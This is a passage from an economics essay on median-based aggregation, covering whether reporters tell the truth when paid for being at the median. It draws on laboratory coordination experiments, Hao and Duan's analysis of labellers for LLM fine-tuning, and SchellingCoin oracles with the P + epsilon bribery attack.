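### What people do in experiments

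Whether people tell the truth when lying would not hurt them is an empirical question. Cason, Saijo and colleagues compared two strategyproof mechanisms in the laboratory, one with many equilibria and one with a single equilibrium, though neither was a median. As Saijo and colleagues describe the design, the mechanism with many equilibria was the pivotal mechanism, in which two people report how much a project is worth to them and someone whose report changes the decision pays for the harm to the other. If the project is worth 5 to one person and −4 to the other, the group should go ahead with it. Yet about half of all possible pairs of reports are equilibria, and in some of them the group rejects the project. The mechanism with a single equilibrium was a Groves–Clarke mechanism for two people with single-peaked preferences.

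*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2006) found that people played their dominant strategies significantly more often in the secure mechanism than in the other one. The result fits the view that extra equilibria make truth-telling less reliable, but it doesn't show that people coordinate on the wrong equilibria. A mechanism has many equilibria because many false reports leave the person making them no worse off, so people in the non-secure mechanism may have had less reason to find out what their best report was. The two mechanisms also involved quite different tasks, one about a yes-or-no project and the other about a value on a scale.

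Louis and colleagues tested the median with 135 students, divided into three treatments that combined votes by the mean, the mean without the highest and lowest votes, or the median. In each of about 80 rounds, groups of five chose a whole number from 1 to 100. Each member had an ideal number and earned 100 points minus the distance between that number and the result. Everyone knew all five ideal numbers, saw the others' votes as they came in, and could change their own vote until time ran out.

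Under the median, the results were on average 2.3 points from the middle ideal number, which was not statistically different from zero. The average distance was 13.3 points when the highest and lowest votes were dropped and 17.0 under the mean. If groups had often settled on arbitrary common votes, the distance under the median would have been much larger. The members with the middle ideal number voted almost exactly as the theory predicts, and the others' votes were roughly as extreme as their ideal numbers.

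*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) found much less honesty. In the experiment, 120 people in groups of five divided 100 units of money among three projects. Half the groups used the mean and half used a normalised median, which takes the median for each project and then rescales the three numbers to add up to 100. Each group played some rounds in which members knew only their own ideal division and others in which they knew everyone's. The table shows the main results.

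| | Mean | Normalised median |
|---|---|---|
| Votes equal to the voter's ideal division | 6.2% | 19.0% |
| Results equal to the truthful result | 0% | 13.5% |
| Pareto efficient results, all rounds | 69.8% | 76.7% |
| Pareto efficient results, ideals known to everyone | 64.8% | 88.9% |

Because of the rescaling, this rule is not strategyproof, and in two of the four sets of preferences one member could gain by lying. But nobody in that position found the right lie, so this can't explain why honesty was so rare. The better explanation is that most false votes did the voter no harm. About 60% of the votes under the normalised median were best responses to truthful votes by the others, although only 19% were truthful. Members whose ideal division decided the result were honest more often than the rest (42% against 19% when everyone knew the ideals). In a questionnaire, some participants said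 they had "tried to irritate the others" when preferences were private.

Puppe and Rollmann conclude that their results don't support partial honesty, since many people who could have told the truth without losing anything chose not to. They add that Block found the same in an earlier experiment on a single scale. Some people may still be slightly averse to lying, but an organiser can't count on everyone being so.

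Puppe and Rollmann also conclude that inefficient equilibria "seem to play no role empirically". But efficiency is a weak test for common reports. A result of 7 for our five raters is the wrong median, yet it is efficient because any change would make either the rater at 2 or the rater at 9 worse off. The distances that Louis and colleagues measured are better evidence.

The two experiments can be reconciled because a group can adopt the right value while most of its members misreport. A rater at 9 who reports 10, or 6, usually leaves the median at 5. This may be good enough for an organiser who needs only the median, but not for one who also wants to use the individual reports, for example to see how much raters disagree or which of them are accurate.

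In the laboratory experiment with a single scale, members who disliked the current result could see who else was on their side and change their votes within seconds, an advantage that many real panels lack. Raters who work alone can't correct a shared misreport this way, but to arrive at one, they need some reason to expect the same number from one another.

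## What changes when the reward goes to whoever is at the median

Raters who care only about the result have no particular reason to match one another, but a reward for being at the median gives them one. Hao and Duan analyse a game in which labellers care only about this reward.

### Hao and Duan's game

As in the training process described earlier, two or more labellers report the probability that the first of two answers is better. For each prompt in each round, the system now adopts the median report instead of averaging the reports. If the number of labellers is even, it adopts the lower of the two middle reports.

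Each labeller wants the most total weight over all rounds. Adopting the median amounts to giving one labeller all the weight on a prompt and the others none. A report on one prompt doesn't affect who the system selects on the next, so each labeller tries to maximise their chance of selection on every prompt. Labellers who tie at the median have an equal chance of selection, which we can treat as splitting one reward equally.

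Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, had earlier studied experts who want to be given more weight. One of their examples was FiveThirtyEight, an election forecaster that published ratings of pollsters. A pollster with a low rating could lose future business. In their model, an expert's weight depends on how close the prediction came to what happened, whereas under the median, a labeller's weight depends only on what the other labellers report.

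Hao and Duan state in Proposition 1 that, at the equilibrium, all the labellers' reports "will converge to an arbitrary point" between 0 and 1, which may not be anyone's own preference. Their proof starts with every labeller but one reporting the same number p. The last labeller has the same chance of getting weight as everyone else if they also report p, but gets none if they report anything else, because that report can't be the median. So nobody gains by reporting something other than p, and this is true whatever number p is.

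### Why honesty stops paying

Suppose the five raters with honest scores of 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9 play the same game on the scale from 0 to 10. If all of them are truthful, the rater at 5 gets the whole reward. The table shows what each rater could get by reporting a different whole number while the other four stay truthful.

| Honest score | Reward for honesty | Best report | Reward for the best report |
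|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | nothing | 6 or 7 | all |
| 4 | nothing | 6 or 7 | all |
| 5 | all | 5, 6 or 7 | all |
| 8 | nothing | 4 or 5 | half |
| 9 | nothing | 4 or 5 | half |

The rater at 9 gets nothing by being honest. If they report 5 instead, the reports become 2, 4, 5, 5 and 8, and they share the reward with the rater whose honest score is 5. Hao and Duan's game allows fractions, so there they could report 4.5 and take the whole reward.

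The rater at 2 can win the reward by reporting 6, which makes them the only person at the median. This also raises the adopted score from 5 to 6, further from what they think is right, so a rater motivated by the outcome would never do it. Because the reward gives raters a reason to misreport, Hao and Duan are correct that the median is not truthful in their game.

### Which sets of reports are equilibria

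Hao and Duan prove that labellers are in equilibrium whenever they all report the same value, but they don't rule out other equilibria. A short argument that isn't in their paper does, as long as labellers know what the others report and don't randomise. Suppose the median is m and someone has reported a different number. That person gets nothing. If they switch to m, the median stays at m, because the switch adds a report at m and none above or below it. They then get a share of the reward, so they gain by switching. In an equilibrium, therefore, everyone reports the median, so all the reports are the same.

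With three or more raters, everyone reporting the same value is an equilibrium, whatever the value. If five raters all report 7, one who switches to a different report can't move the median and loses a fifth of the reward, so 7 is the only best reply to four other 7s. Raters motivated by the outcome instead of the reward could return to honesty one at a time without losing anything.

Hao and Duan state the proposition for two or more labellers, but it fails for exactly two. With two reports, the lower-median convention selects the smaller one. If both labellers report 0.7, either can report 0.6 and take the whole reward, so the proof is wrong in this case to assume that a lone different report can't be the median. Either labeller can gain in the same way whenever both report the same value above 0. At 0, neither can go lower, and a labeller who goes higher loses their half of the reward,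 so 0 is the only equilibrium. Both labellers then report that the second answer is certainly better, whatever that answer is.

Adopting the higher of the two reports would lead both labellers to report 1 instead. Picking one of the two at random would give each labeller a 50% chance of being picked whatever they reported, so they would have no reason to lie or to be careful.

These results depend partly on splitting the reward. If the organiser instead pays a full bonus to everyone at the median, two labellers gain nothing by undercutting each other, and any common value is an equilibrium for them too.

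### Groups and a preference for honesty

When all five raters report the same value, three of them can gain by switching together to another one. If everyone reports 7, each gets a fifth of the reward. If three of them switch to 5, the median becomes 5 and those three get a third each, while the other two get nothing. The other two then have a reason to switch as well, and once they do, everyone reports 5 and gets a fifth again.

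When raters cared about the result, a majority would make such a move only if it preferred the new value. Here any three raters can gain by moving together to any other value, and they would gain just as much by going from 5 to 7. Only common reports are equilibria, and a majority can always gain by leaving a common report together, so the game with five raters has no strong equilibrium.

A slight preference for honesty doesn't help much either, though any such preference was enough when reporters cared about the outcome. Suppose the total reward is £10 and a rater would pay up to c to avoid lying. If the other four report 7, a rater with a different honest score gets £2 by matching them, so they will be honest only if c is at least £2. If the others are truthful, the rater whose honest score is 2 can get the full £10 by reporting 6, so keeping everyone honest requires c to be at least £10.

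A fixed total reward of £10 is less tempting in a large group that already agrees. With 100 raters, matching the others is worth only 10p. But if the organiser pays £10 to each rater at the median, matching is worth £10 however many raters there are.

### Whether reports actually converge

According to Proposition 1, reports will converge, but the proof shows only that once everyone reports p, nobody has a reason to report anything else. It does not show how, or whether, everyone would come to report p.

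We can see what might happen by letting the five raters take turns changing their reports. Each sees the others' current reports and chooses the whole number that earns the most. If two numbers earn the same, they choose the one closer to their honest score. The table shows two runs of this process, one starting with the highest rater and one with the lowest. It always lists the reports in order of the raters' honest scores.

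| Turn | Highest rater first | Lowest rater first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 4, 5, 8, 9 | 2, 4, 5, 8, 9 |
| 1 | 2, 4, 5, 8, 5 | 6, 4, 5, 8, 9 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 5, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 5, 8, 9 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 7, 7, 9 |
| 5 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 7, 7, 7 |
| 6 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 |

The raters end up at a common report in each case, but it is 4 in one and 7 in the other. The cases differ only in who moved first, and neither report equals the true median, which is 5.

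If raters can report fractions, the same process never reaches a common report. When the other four reports all differ, a rater does best by reporting a value strictly between the middle two, which earns the whole reward. The five reports are then all different again, so the next rater can do the same. The reports may get closer together, but no two ever become equal. Hao and Duan's labellers can report any number between 0 and 1, so they need an argument for saying that reports "converge" in their game, and Hao and Duan don't give one.

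Labellers in a real project rarely see each other's current reports, so this turn-taking is only an illustration. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, study a more realistic process for a related scheme called output agreement, which pays people when their report matches a peer's. In their example, people grade essays as high or low. Each grader's impression is finer than those two grades. It is the sum of the essay's quality and a personal error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance. The organiser announces a threshold, and graders are supposed to report "high" if their impression is above it.

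Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and a grader's impression is 0.11. Under the threshold rule, the grader should report "high". But part of that impression is probably personal error, so the grader expects a peer's impression to be lower and sees only about a 48% chance that it is above 0.1. Reporting "low" therefore has the higher expected reward. Once graders near the threshold do this, the threshold has in effect risen, and graders slightly further up have a reason to switch too. The drift continues until everyone reports "low" whatever they think of the essay. A threshold below 0 leads to everyone reporting "high". Only a threshold of exactly 0 is an equilibrium, and even the smallest deviation from it starts the drift.

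The drift can be fast. In this example, a grader expects a peer's impression to be half their own, so the best reply to any threshold is a threshold twice as high. If all graders adjusted fully in each round, the threshold would rise from 0.1 to 3.2 in five rounds, and the share of "high" reports would fall from 47% to about 1%. Frongillo and colleagues assume that only a few people adjust at a time, which slows the drift but leads to the same outcome.

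Suppose three labellers can report only 0 or 1. If the other two disagree, a labeller gets half the reward whichever side they join. If the other two agree, joining them earns a third and opposing them earns nothing. So the labeller should report the value the others are more likely to agree on, which is also the value either one of them is more likely to report. Output agreement creates exactly the same incentive, so reports drift toward a common value here too.

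This drift doesn't happen in every case. People have to learn how others are reporting before they can adjust, and Frongillo and colleagues note that when impressions cluster around several different values, some thresholds in between can be stable. When the drift does happen, it ends at one of the two extremes, depending on the starting threshold.

A proof that identical reports are an equilibrium is weak evidence that a given set of labellers is reporting the same value. In some public procurement auctions, the contract goes to the firm whose bid is closest to the average. Albano, Bianchi and Spagnolo, in *Bid Average Methods in Procurement*, show that firms should then submit identical bids, which makes the choice of winner random. But *Level-k Thinking in Average Bid Procurement Auctions* (2013) reports that real bids in these auctions differ systematically from the equilibrium predictions.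 The proposed explanation is that some bidders think fewer steps ahead than others, and the same may well be true of labellers.

### Reports that follow a shared observation

Proposition 1 allows the common report to differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose all labellers can see whether the first answer contains an arithmetic mistake, and they all report 0.1 if it does and 0.9 if it doesn't. With three or more labellers, nobody gains by reporting something else, for the same reason as before, but the reports contain useful information. If everyone knows which answer is better, and knows that the others know it, telling the truth is also an equilibrium of this kind.

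In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) analyse how much information reports can contain when two people earn more the closer their reports are. Whatever the question, there is an equilibrium in which both give the right answer according to their common knowledge, meaning what both know, both know that both know, and so on. For example, someone who recognises a woodcock in a photo may label it "bird" because the other person might not know the species. The same logic applies to three or more labellers who want to be at the median. If only one of them spots a subtle error in a proof, that labeller does best to report as if they hadn't seen it.

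This loss is hard to avoid when the organiser can't check the answers. Waggoner and Chen prove that no scheme without such checks can guarantee a strict equilibrium (one in which anyone who changes their report does worse) that reveals more than common knowledge, unless the organiser assumes something about what people know. Equilibria that reveal nothing exist alongside the informative one.

People who start from honest answers and reason about each other may also miss the informative equilibrium. In an example adapted from Waggoner and Chen, two labellers say which of two answers, A or B, is better, and each earns 1 if they agree. There are three possible situations:

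| Situation | Probability | Better answer | What the first labeller knows | What the second labeller knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | A | it is situation 1 | it is 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 35% | B | it is 2 or 3 | it is 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 25% | B | it is 2 or 3 | it is situation 3 |

If the second labeller is honest, they report A in situations 1 and 2, because situation 1 is more likely. When the first labeller knows that it is situation 2 or 3, B is certainly better, but there is a 58% chance that it is situation 2, in which the second labeller reports A. So the first labeller reports A as well, and therefore always reports A. The second labeller's best reply is to do the same. They always agree on A without either intending to mislead anyone, even though B is better 60% of the time and both of them know it in situation 3.

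### What changed in the 2026 version

Hao and Duan's longer version from May 2026, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, no longer contains Proposition 1. Hao and Duan (2026) now describe the median as group-strategyproof when people have single-peaked preferences, citing Moulin. In their 2024 introduction, they promised to prove that the median "is no longer truthful" in their setting and that its regret doesn't vanish, but in the 2026 introduction they promise only the regret result.

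Appendix C, which contains the proofs for the median, matches the new introduction because it proves the regret result and nothing about equilibria. Other parts of the paper don't match. The section after the one on the median groups the median with schemes that have "untruthful worker feedback". The conclusion lists it among the methods that Hao and Duan say they have proved not to be truthful, although the new version contains no such proof for the median.

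Both descriptions of the median can be right, because they concern people with different motives. The workers in the 2026 model still want influence or payment, which Hao and Duan measure by total weight, so Moulin's result doesn't cover them. If adopting a worker's report still means giving that worker the weight, the 2024 proof applies as before, with the same exception for two workers. Leaving out the proposition doesn't show that it was wrong.

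The idea behind the proposition survives in the analysis of a different scheme. Some crowdsourcing platforms estimate the right answers and each worker's reliability together, from the reports alone, using a method called expectation-maximisation. Hao and Duan show that a worker can look more reliable by siding with the majority. Their formula gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose there are five workers, the platform initially assumes that each is right 70% of the time, and it has a flat prior about their reliability. The other four all report 1. A worker who thinks 1 has only a 30% chance of being right can raise their expected weight from about 0.45 to 0.66 by reporting 1 for certain. (Here, "truthful" workers report 1 or 0 at random, with the probabilities they believe in.)

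### The two motives compared

Whether a median is truthful depends on what the reporters are assumed to want. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, labellers care about how the trained model behaves, and a rule based on medians is approximately strategyproof. Hao and Duan's labellers care about being selected, and a median is not strategyproof for them. The table compares the two motives for an ordinary median with five raters, assuming that outcome-motivated raters have single-peaked preferences and that those at the median split the reward equally.

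| | Outcome-motivated reporters | Reward-motivated reporters |
|---|---|---|
| What they want | An adopted value close to their ideal | A share of the reward for being at the median |
| Best report for the rater at 9 if the others report 2, 4, 5 and 8 | 9, or anything else from 5 up | 4 or 5 in whole numbers, or anything between them if fractions are allowed |
| Is truth a dominant strategy? | Yes | No |
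| Is truth-telling by everyone an equilibrium? | Always | Only if all five honest reports are the same |
| Is a common report of 7 an equilibrium? | Yes, but leaving it alone costs nothing | Yes, and leaving it alone costs a fifth of the reward |
| Are there equilibria with differing reports? | Yes, many | No, unless raters randomise or are unsure what the others will report |
| Who can gain by leaving a common report together? | A majority, if the common report isn't the median of the ideal values | Any three raters, by moving to any other value |
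| What does a slight preference for honesty do? | Leaves truth-telling as the only equilibrium | Nothing, unless it outweighs the lost share |
| Main result | Moulin's theorem | Proposition 1 of Hao and Duan |

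## Which common value groups settle on in experiments

When pay depends on being near the median, any common value can be an equilibrium, so an organiser can't use theory to predict whether five raters will all report 4, all report 7 or do something else. Economists have studied this in the laboratory since the early 1990s, mostly with games in which the players have no opinion to report and only try to pick a number close to the group's median.

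### The 1991 experiment

The best-known of these games is from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (1991). Groups of nine chose whole numbers from 1 to 7, usually for ten rounds. Everyone knew the rules, and nobody could talk. After each round, the experimenters announced the median.

In the main treatment, a player who chose x when the median was M earned, in dollars,

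0.1M − 0.05(M − x)² + 0.6.

The first term raises everyone's payoff when the median is high, and the second lowers each player's payoff the further their choice is from the median. Suppose the median is 5. A player who chose 7 earns 0.50 − 0.20 + 0.60 = $0.90, while a player who chose 5 earns $1.10. If all nine had chosen 7, each would have earned $1.30.

As before, any common choice is an equilibrium, but the players would all prefer that everyone chose 7. If nine players are at 5 and five of them switch to 7, the median becomes 7 and those five gain 20 cents each, while the four who stay at 5 still earn $1.10. But a player who switches alone loses 20 cents.

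The other two treatments each dropped one part of the formula. One still paid more for higher medians but paid nothing to a player who missed the median, whether by 1 or by 6. This is close to the all-or-nothing bonus for matching the median, except that the bonus grows with the median.

The other treatment kept only the penalty. Players earned a fixed amount minus 0.05(M − x)², so being 1 away from the median cost 5 cents, being 3 away cost 45 cents, and being 6 away cost $1.80. All seven common values pay the same, so players have no financial reason to prefer one to another. The number 4 stands out a little because it is in the middle. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2008), who reran all three games for *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination*, note that 4 also has the best worst case, since a player who chooses it can never be more than 3 from the median.

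The table shows the results as reported in Crawford (1997), *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*. The average first choices are estimates from Crawford's statistical model.

| | Main treatment | Higher pay for higher medians, nothing for a miss | Penalty for distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of nine | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| First-round choices | 15% chose 7 | 52% chose 7 | 41% chose 4 |
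| Estimated average first choice | 4.75 | 6.26 | 4.71 |
| Groups whose final median equalled their first | 6 | 3 | 3 |

All twelve groups ended at the median of their own first round. That median varied between groups within each treatment, so groups playing by the same rules settled on different numbers. In the main treatment, all six groups started and finished below 7. None settled on 3, the safest choice in that game because it always pays at least 50 cents.

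The numbers 7, 7 and 4 in the second row are the predictions of Harsanyi and Selten's general theory of equilibrium selection, which attempts to pick out one equilibrium for almost any game. In the main treatment, its prediction matched 15% of first choices, about what one would expect if players picked one of the seven numbers at random. It did better in the other two treatments but still missed roughly half of the first choices.

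The average first choice was almost the same in the main treatment as in the one with only the penalty, so the extra pay for high medians seems to have made little difference when players also had to worry about distance from the median. When the penalty was the same for every miss, more than half of the players started with 7, probably because a middling number could no longer reduce the loss from a miss, which left 7 as the obvious choice.

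The treatment with only the penalty is the most relevant to an organiser who pays people for reporting close to the median. Each of its three groups settled on a common value, but that value was not the same in all three. The average first choice was above the midpoint, although the payoffs did not favour high numbers. Three groups are a very small sample, but no one could have predicted from the payoffs alone where a particular group would end up.

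The players' numbers from 1 to 7 didn't rate an essay or an AI answer, so nobody in a group that settled on 5 was giving up an honest opinion. The experiment provides good evidence that people can quickly find a common value without talking, but none that they would give up an honest estimate to do so. The players also faced the same game in every round, whereas raters usually see a new item each time. Raters whose median was 5 on the last answer might report 5 again for the next, or they might start from their own opinion of the new answer.

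### Why the first median lasts

Crawford explains the results with a simple model of learning. From the second round on, each player chooses

β × (last median) + (1 − β) × (own last choice) + personal shock,

where β is between 0 and 1. A player with β = 1 copies the last median, and one with a small β mostly sticks to their previous choice. The personal shock is zero on average. It stands for the different ways in which people interpret the same announcement, for example when one player expects the group to climb and another doesn't. These shocks start out large and shrink as the players learn to predict one another.

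Suppose for now that there are no shocks after the first round. Nine players choose 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7, so the median is 5, and β is one half. Everyone then moves halfway towards 5, and since the model allows fractions, the choices become 3.5, 4, 4.5, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 5.5, 6 and 6. The median is still 5, because the players who were below it are still below it and those who were above it are still above it. Repeating this brings the other choices closer to 5 but never changes the median.

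Suppose that in the second round the player at 5 has a hunch that the group will move up and chooses 6. The fifth-highest choice is then 5.5, and in the next round everyone moves toward 5.5 instead of 5. Without further shocks, the group will stay at 5.5, even if the hunch lasted only one round. Early uncertainty can therefore affect choices long after everyone has learned what to expect.

The model also explains why groups playing for the median don't slide steadily up or down. Crawford derives an approximation for where a group will end up on average:

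expected final value = α + μβS.

Here α is the average first choice, and S is the spread of the players' choices, summed over all rounds. The number μ is how far the announced statistic tends to lie from the centre of the choices, in standard deviations. For the median, μ is zero because hunches above and below the middle balance out on average, so the expected final value is α.

The result is very different when pay depends on the group's lowest choice instead of its median, as it did in a similar game that the same team had earlier run with groups of 14 to 16. For the lowest of 15 choices, μ is −1.74. Crawford estimates α at 5.45 and β at 0.25 and thinks S is very unlikely to be below 10, which gives an expected final value of at most 5.45 − 4.35 = 1.10. The groups did move towards 1 in all nine trials, according to Crawford's *Traditional, Evolutionary, and Adaptive Approaches to Equilibrium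 Selection* (1998). An organiser who pays for closeness to the lowest report should therefore expect reports to fall towards the bottom of the scale, rather than stay roughly where they began, as they should under the median.

"Roughly" is needed because the first median probably lasts less reliably than the result of twelve out of twelve suggests. In Crawford's estimated model, differences in the first median account for 46% of the variance of the final median in the main treatment, and for 58% and 81% in the other two. Most of the remaining variance comes from the next few rounds. If there had been more groups, some would presumably have drifted a step or so from their first median.

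Persistence also depends on the payoffs. In the 1991 games, a player's best reply to any median is to choose that same number. Feri and colleagues describe another median game, called the continental divide, with two symmetric equilibria, at 3 and at 12, and higher pay at 12. If players adjust to the median they have just seen, a first median of 7 or lower leads to 3 and a first median of 8 or higher leads to 12, so one person's first choice could determine where the group ends up.

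### Is it the first median or the people?

Three later studies used the same payoffs and again found that groups had difficulty moving away from the first median, according to *When and Why?*, a survey of such games by Devetag and Ortmann (2006). Van Huyck and colleagues had attributed this to the "historical accident of the initial median".

But the group's own members produce the first median. Cautious people may start low and stay low because they are cautious, even if they ignore the first median. In *How large looms the ghost of the past?*, Al-Ubaydli (2009) separated the effect of the first median from the effect of members' caution by assigning the first median at random.

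Players in the game chose between a safe option that always paid $3 and a risky one that paid $5 if the median player also chose it and $1 otherwise. In some sessions, three people played two rounds with four computers, which all made the same random choice and so determined the median. The three people then played a final round without the computers. In other sessions, seven people played two rounds, then one dropped out and the rest split into two groups of three.

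All 12 groups of three kept the earlier median in the final round when people had produced it. When computers had produced it, all 9 groups with a good precedent kept it, but only 3 of the 10 with a bad precedent did. A bad precedent thus lowered the chance of a good final result by 30 percentage points relative to a good one, compared with an apparent 100 points in the sessions without computers. Al-Ubaydli also found that players who chose the safe option in the first round were more risk-averse in a separate test, which fits the idea that cautious groups create their own bad precedents.

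The 30 points may be too low for an ordinary group. Everyone knew that computers had set the precedent and were now gone, so the precedent gave players little information about what the other two people would do. A median set by one's actual partners is a much better guide. The seven groups that escaped also had a reason to leave, since a successful move raised each player's pay from $3 to $5. A pure reward for closeness gives players no such reason.

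### What moves a group to another value

Auctioning places in the game produced the most striking change. In 1993, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had 18 people bid in each round for nine places in the main median game. The price rose until about nine bidders were left, and the experimenters announced the final price before the winners chose their numbers. All eight groups reached 7 within three to five rounds, whereas all six groups that played without an auction had ended below 7.

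The bidding took the price to a level that players could recover only if everyone chose 7. Each player earns $1.20 if everyone chooses 6, so anyone who pays more than that must expect 7 or be willing to lose money. The winners can infer this about one another from the price, and Crawford attributes about half of the improvement to this inference. The other half comes mostly from who wins. The nine highest bidders tend to be the most optimistic people, so the median of their choices is roughly the fifth highest among all 18. This puts μ well above zero for the full set of 18 people, and the group drifts upwards.

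Auctions don't always work this well, as Crawford notes, citing later experiments by Cachon and Camerer and by Weber. They would be little use to an organiser who pays only for closeness, because participants then couldn't infer any particular value from a high price.

Much the same is true of several other conditions that Devetag and Ortmann review. Groups drifted towards better-paid values when van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin gave them 101 options and twice as many rounds, although it is hard to tell which change was responsible. Goeree and Holt found that players in groups of three reached the best-paid value more often when high choices cost them less. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that failure to reach the best equilibrium is probably the exception, in and outside the laboratory. That may be right for games that have a best equilibrium, but these changes help by making a better value more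 attractive or the move towards it less risky, and there is no better value when players face only a penalty for distance.

Deciding in teams also helped. Feri and colleagues had five parties play 20 rounds, where each party was either one person or a team of three who could chat before agreeing on a number. Across six games, including the three from 1991, teams earned about 20% more per person than individuals did. The researchers' analysis suggests that teams think more about what they could earn at other values, which again matters only if some values pay more than others.

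Communication among all the players can help them agree on a value even when every value pays the same. Blume and Ortmann let groups of nine send costless messages about what they intended to choose, and this was enough to produce efficient coordination in games based on van Huyck and colleagues' designs. Raters paid only for closeness could use such messages to agree on any number, including one that none of them believes.

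## Schemes that pay people for reporting close to the median

Paying people only for closeness to the median gives them a reason to agree on a value, but not on any particular one. Some organisers pay for closeness anyway because they cannot check the answers. They hope the truth will be a focal point, meaning a value that people expect one another to choose because it stands out.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, illustrates the idea in *SchellingCoin* (2014) with two prisoners in separate rooms who go free only if they pick the same number from a list of eight. If both picked at random, they would match one time in eight. But one number is 100,000 and the others look like 76,241 or 132,156, so Buterin expects most people to pick 100,000. The name SchellingCoin refers to the economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced focal points.

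### How SchellingCoin works

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator. Ethereum can also run small programs that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. These programs can't look anything up outside the ledger, so two people who want to bet on the dollar price of ether, Ethereum's currency, need someone to report that price. Buterin proposed asking many people and adopting the median. Buterin (2014), in *Advanced Contract Programming Example*, sets out a fuller version:

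1. Each person chooses a price and submits a deposit together with a hash, which is a string of characters computed from the price, the person's account address and a random number. The hash commits them to the price without revealing it.
2. When submissions close, everyone discloses their price. The program checks it against the hash and ignores any price that doesn't match.
3. The program sorts the prices from lowest to highest.
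4. People between the 25th and 75th percentiles, weighted by deposit, get their deposit back with a small reward. Everyone else gets it back minus a small penalty.
5. The program adopts the median, also weighted by deposit.

Buterin includes a test with seven people, one of whom fails to disclose a valid price. The table shows how the rules treat the other six.

| Price | Deposit | Running total | Result |
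|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 200 | 200 | Penalty |
| 126 | 900 | 1,100 | Reward |
| 127 | 500 | 1,600 | Reward, and the program adopts this price |
| 128 | 300 | 1,900 | Reward |
| 133 | 300 | 2,200 | Penalty |
| 135 | 150 | 2,350 | Penalty |

The running total of deposits passes the halfway point (1,175) at 127, so 127 is the median. The rewards go to the people who reported 126, 127 and 128, because their deposits cover the range from a quarter of the total (587.5) to three quarters (1,762.5). The reward and penalty are tiny relative to the deposit. In Buterin's example, someone who deposits 1,000,000 units gains 90 for reporting inside the rewarded band and loses 30 for reporting outside it, though a new round starts roughly every 20 to 25 minutes.

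If a scheme pays the middle half of reports instead of only those exactly at the median, people can miss the median slightly and still earn a reward, but any common value is still an equilibrium. With five people and equal deposits, the program pays the middle three. If all five report 7 and the program breaks ties at random, each has a 60% chance of a reward. If one person reports anything else, that report is first or last in the sorted list, so that person certainly pays the penalty.

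The hashes stop people from adjusting to one another's current reports. Each person has only the question to guide them, which helps if the truth is the obvious answer. But people can still announce in advance what they will report.

### When the truth is a good focal point

The truth is easiest to agree on when anyone can look it up with little effort and everyone who does finds the same figure. The last asking price for ether on a named exchange at an exact time meets both conditions, and Buterin suggests defining questions this way. The drawback is that the result then depends on a single exchange.

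A vaguer question allows what Buterin calls micro-cheating. If reasonable people could put the price anywhere from $99 to $101, someone who would profit from a high price can report $100.50 and probably stay in the band. Others who expect this will raise their own reports to stay in the band. Buterin suggests rounding the price to two significant digits or choosing reporters with opposing interests.

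Sometimes a particular source is easier to agree on than the truth. Buterin imagines that bitcoin trades on three exchanges and that everyone reports the price from the most popular one, MtGox, because they expect everyone else to. If a hack then drives the price down to $100 on MtGox alone, each person may still do best by reporting $100.

Questions that take work to answer are less suitable still. A post on the Ethereum Research forum, *Decentralized decision making*, proposes that jurors each report a number from 0 to 1 and be paid from a fixed budget according to how close their number is to the median. One reader replied that this sounded like a Keynesian beauty contest, in which people win by guessing what the others will choose. The proposer answered that jurors who can't talk to each other can coordinate only by studying the case.

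But jurors could also all report 0.5 without reading anything. Suppose five jurors share £100, and each values the effort of studying the case at £5. If they all study it and agree, each is left with £15. If they all report 0.5, each keeps £20, and a juror who studies the case alone and reports what they found spends the effort and isn't paid. The proposer's argument works only if the jurors don't think of all reporting 0.5, or if each expects the others to be conscientious.

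### Bribes that may cost nothing

Anyone with more than half of the voting weight can set the median alone. In 2014, Buterin thought a group with 49% could probably break SchellingCoin by announcing a false value, since others would follow for fear of being left out. A group with 1% could offer a tiny bribe for reporting its value, which in theory should make everyone switch. Buterin called this absurd in practice because getting everyone to abandon the truth together would be so hard.

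Less than a year later, Andrew Miller devised a more serious attack. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes it for a vote on whether a claim is true, but it also works for a median. Suppose five raters each get £2 if their report equals the median, and the truth is 5. An attacker who wants the result to be 7 promises £2.01 to each rater who reports 7, but only if the median is not 7. The table shows what one rater earns when the other four agree.

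| | The others report 5 | The others report 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Report 5 | £2 | nothing |
| Report 7 without the bribe | nothing | £2 |
| Report 7 with the bribe | £2.01 | £2 |

With the bribe, reporting 7 pays more in both columns. Even a rater who is sure that the attack will fail should report 7, because the attacker covers the loss. If everyone reasons this way, the median is 7 and the attacker pays nothing. The attacker can lose at most £4.02, since a third report of 7 would make 7 the median. The raters must believe the promise, but a program on a blockchain can hold the money and pay it out automatically.

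*The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) describes a similar weakness in many systems that rely on agreement: an attack costs nothing if the attacker is large enough to succeed. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) adds that Schelling meant focal points for situations in which people can't communicate fully or make binding agreements, whereas people on a public blockchain can do both.

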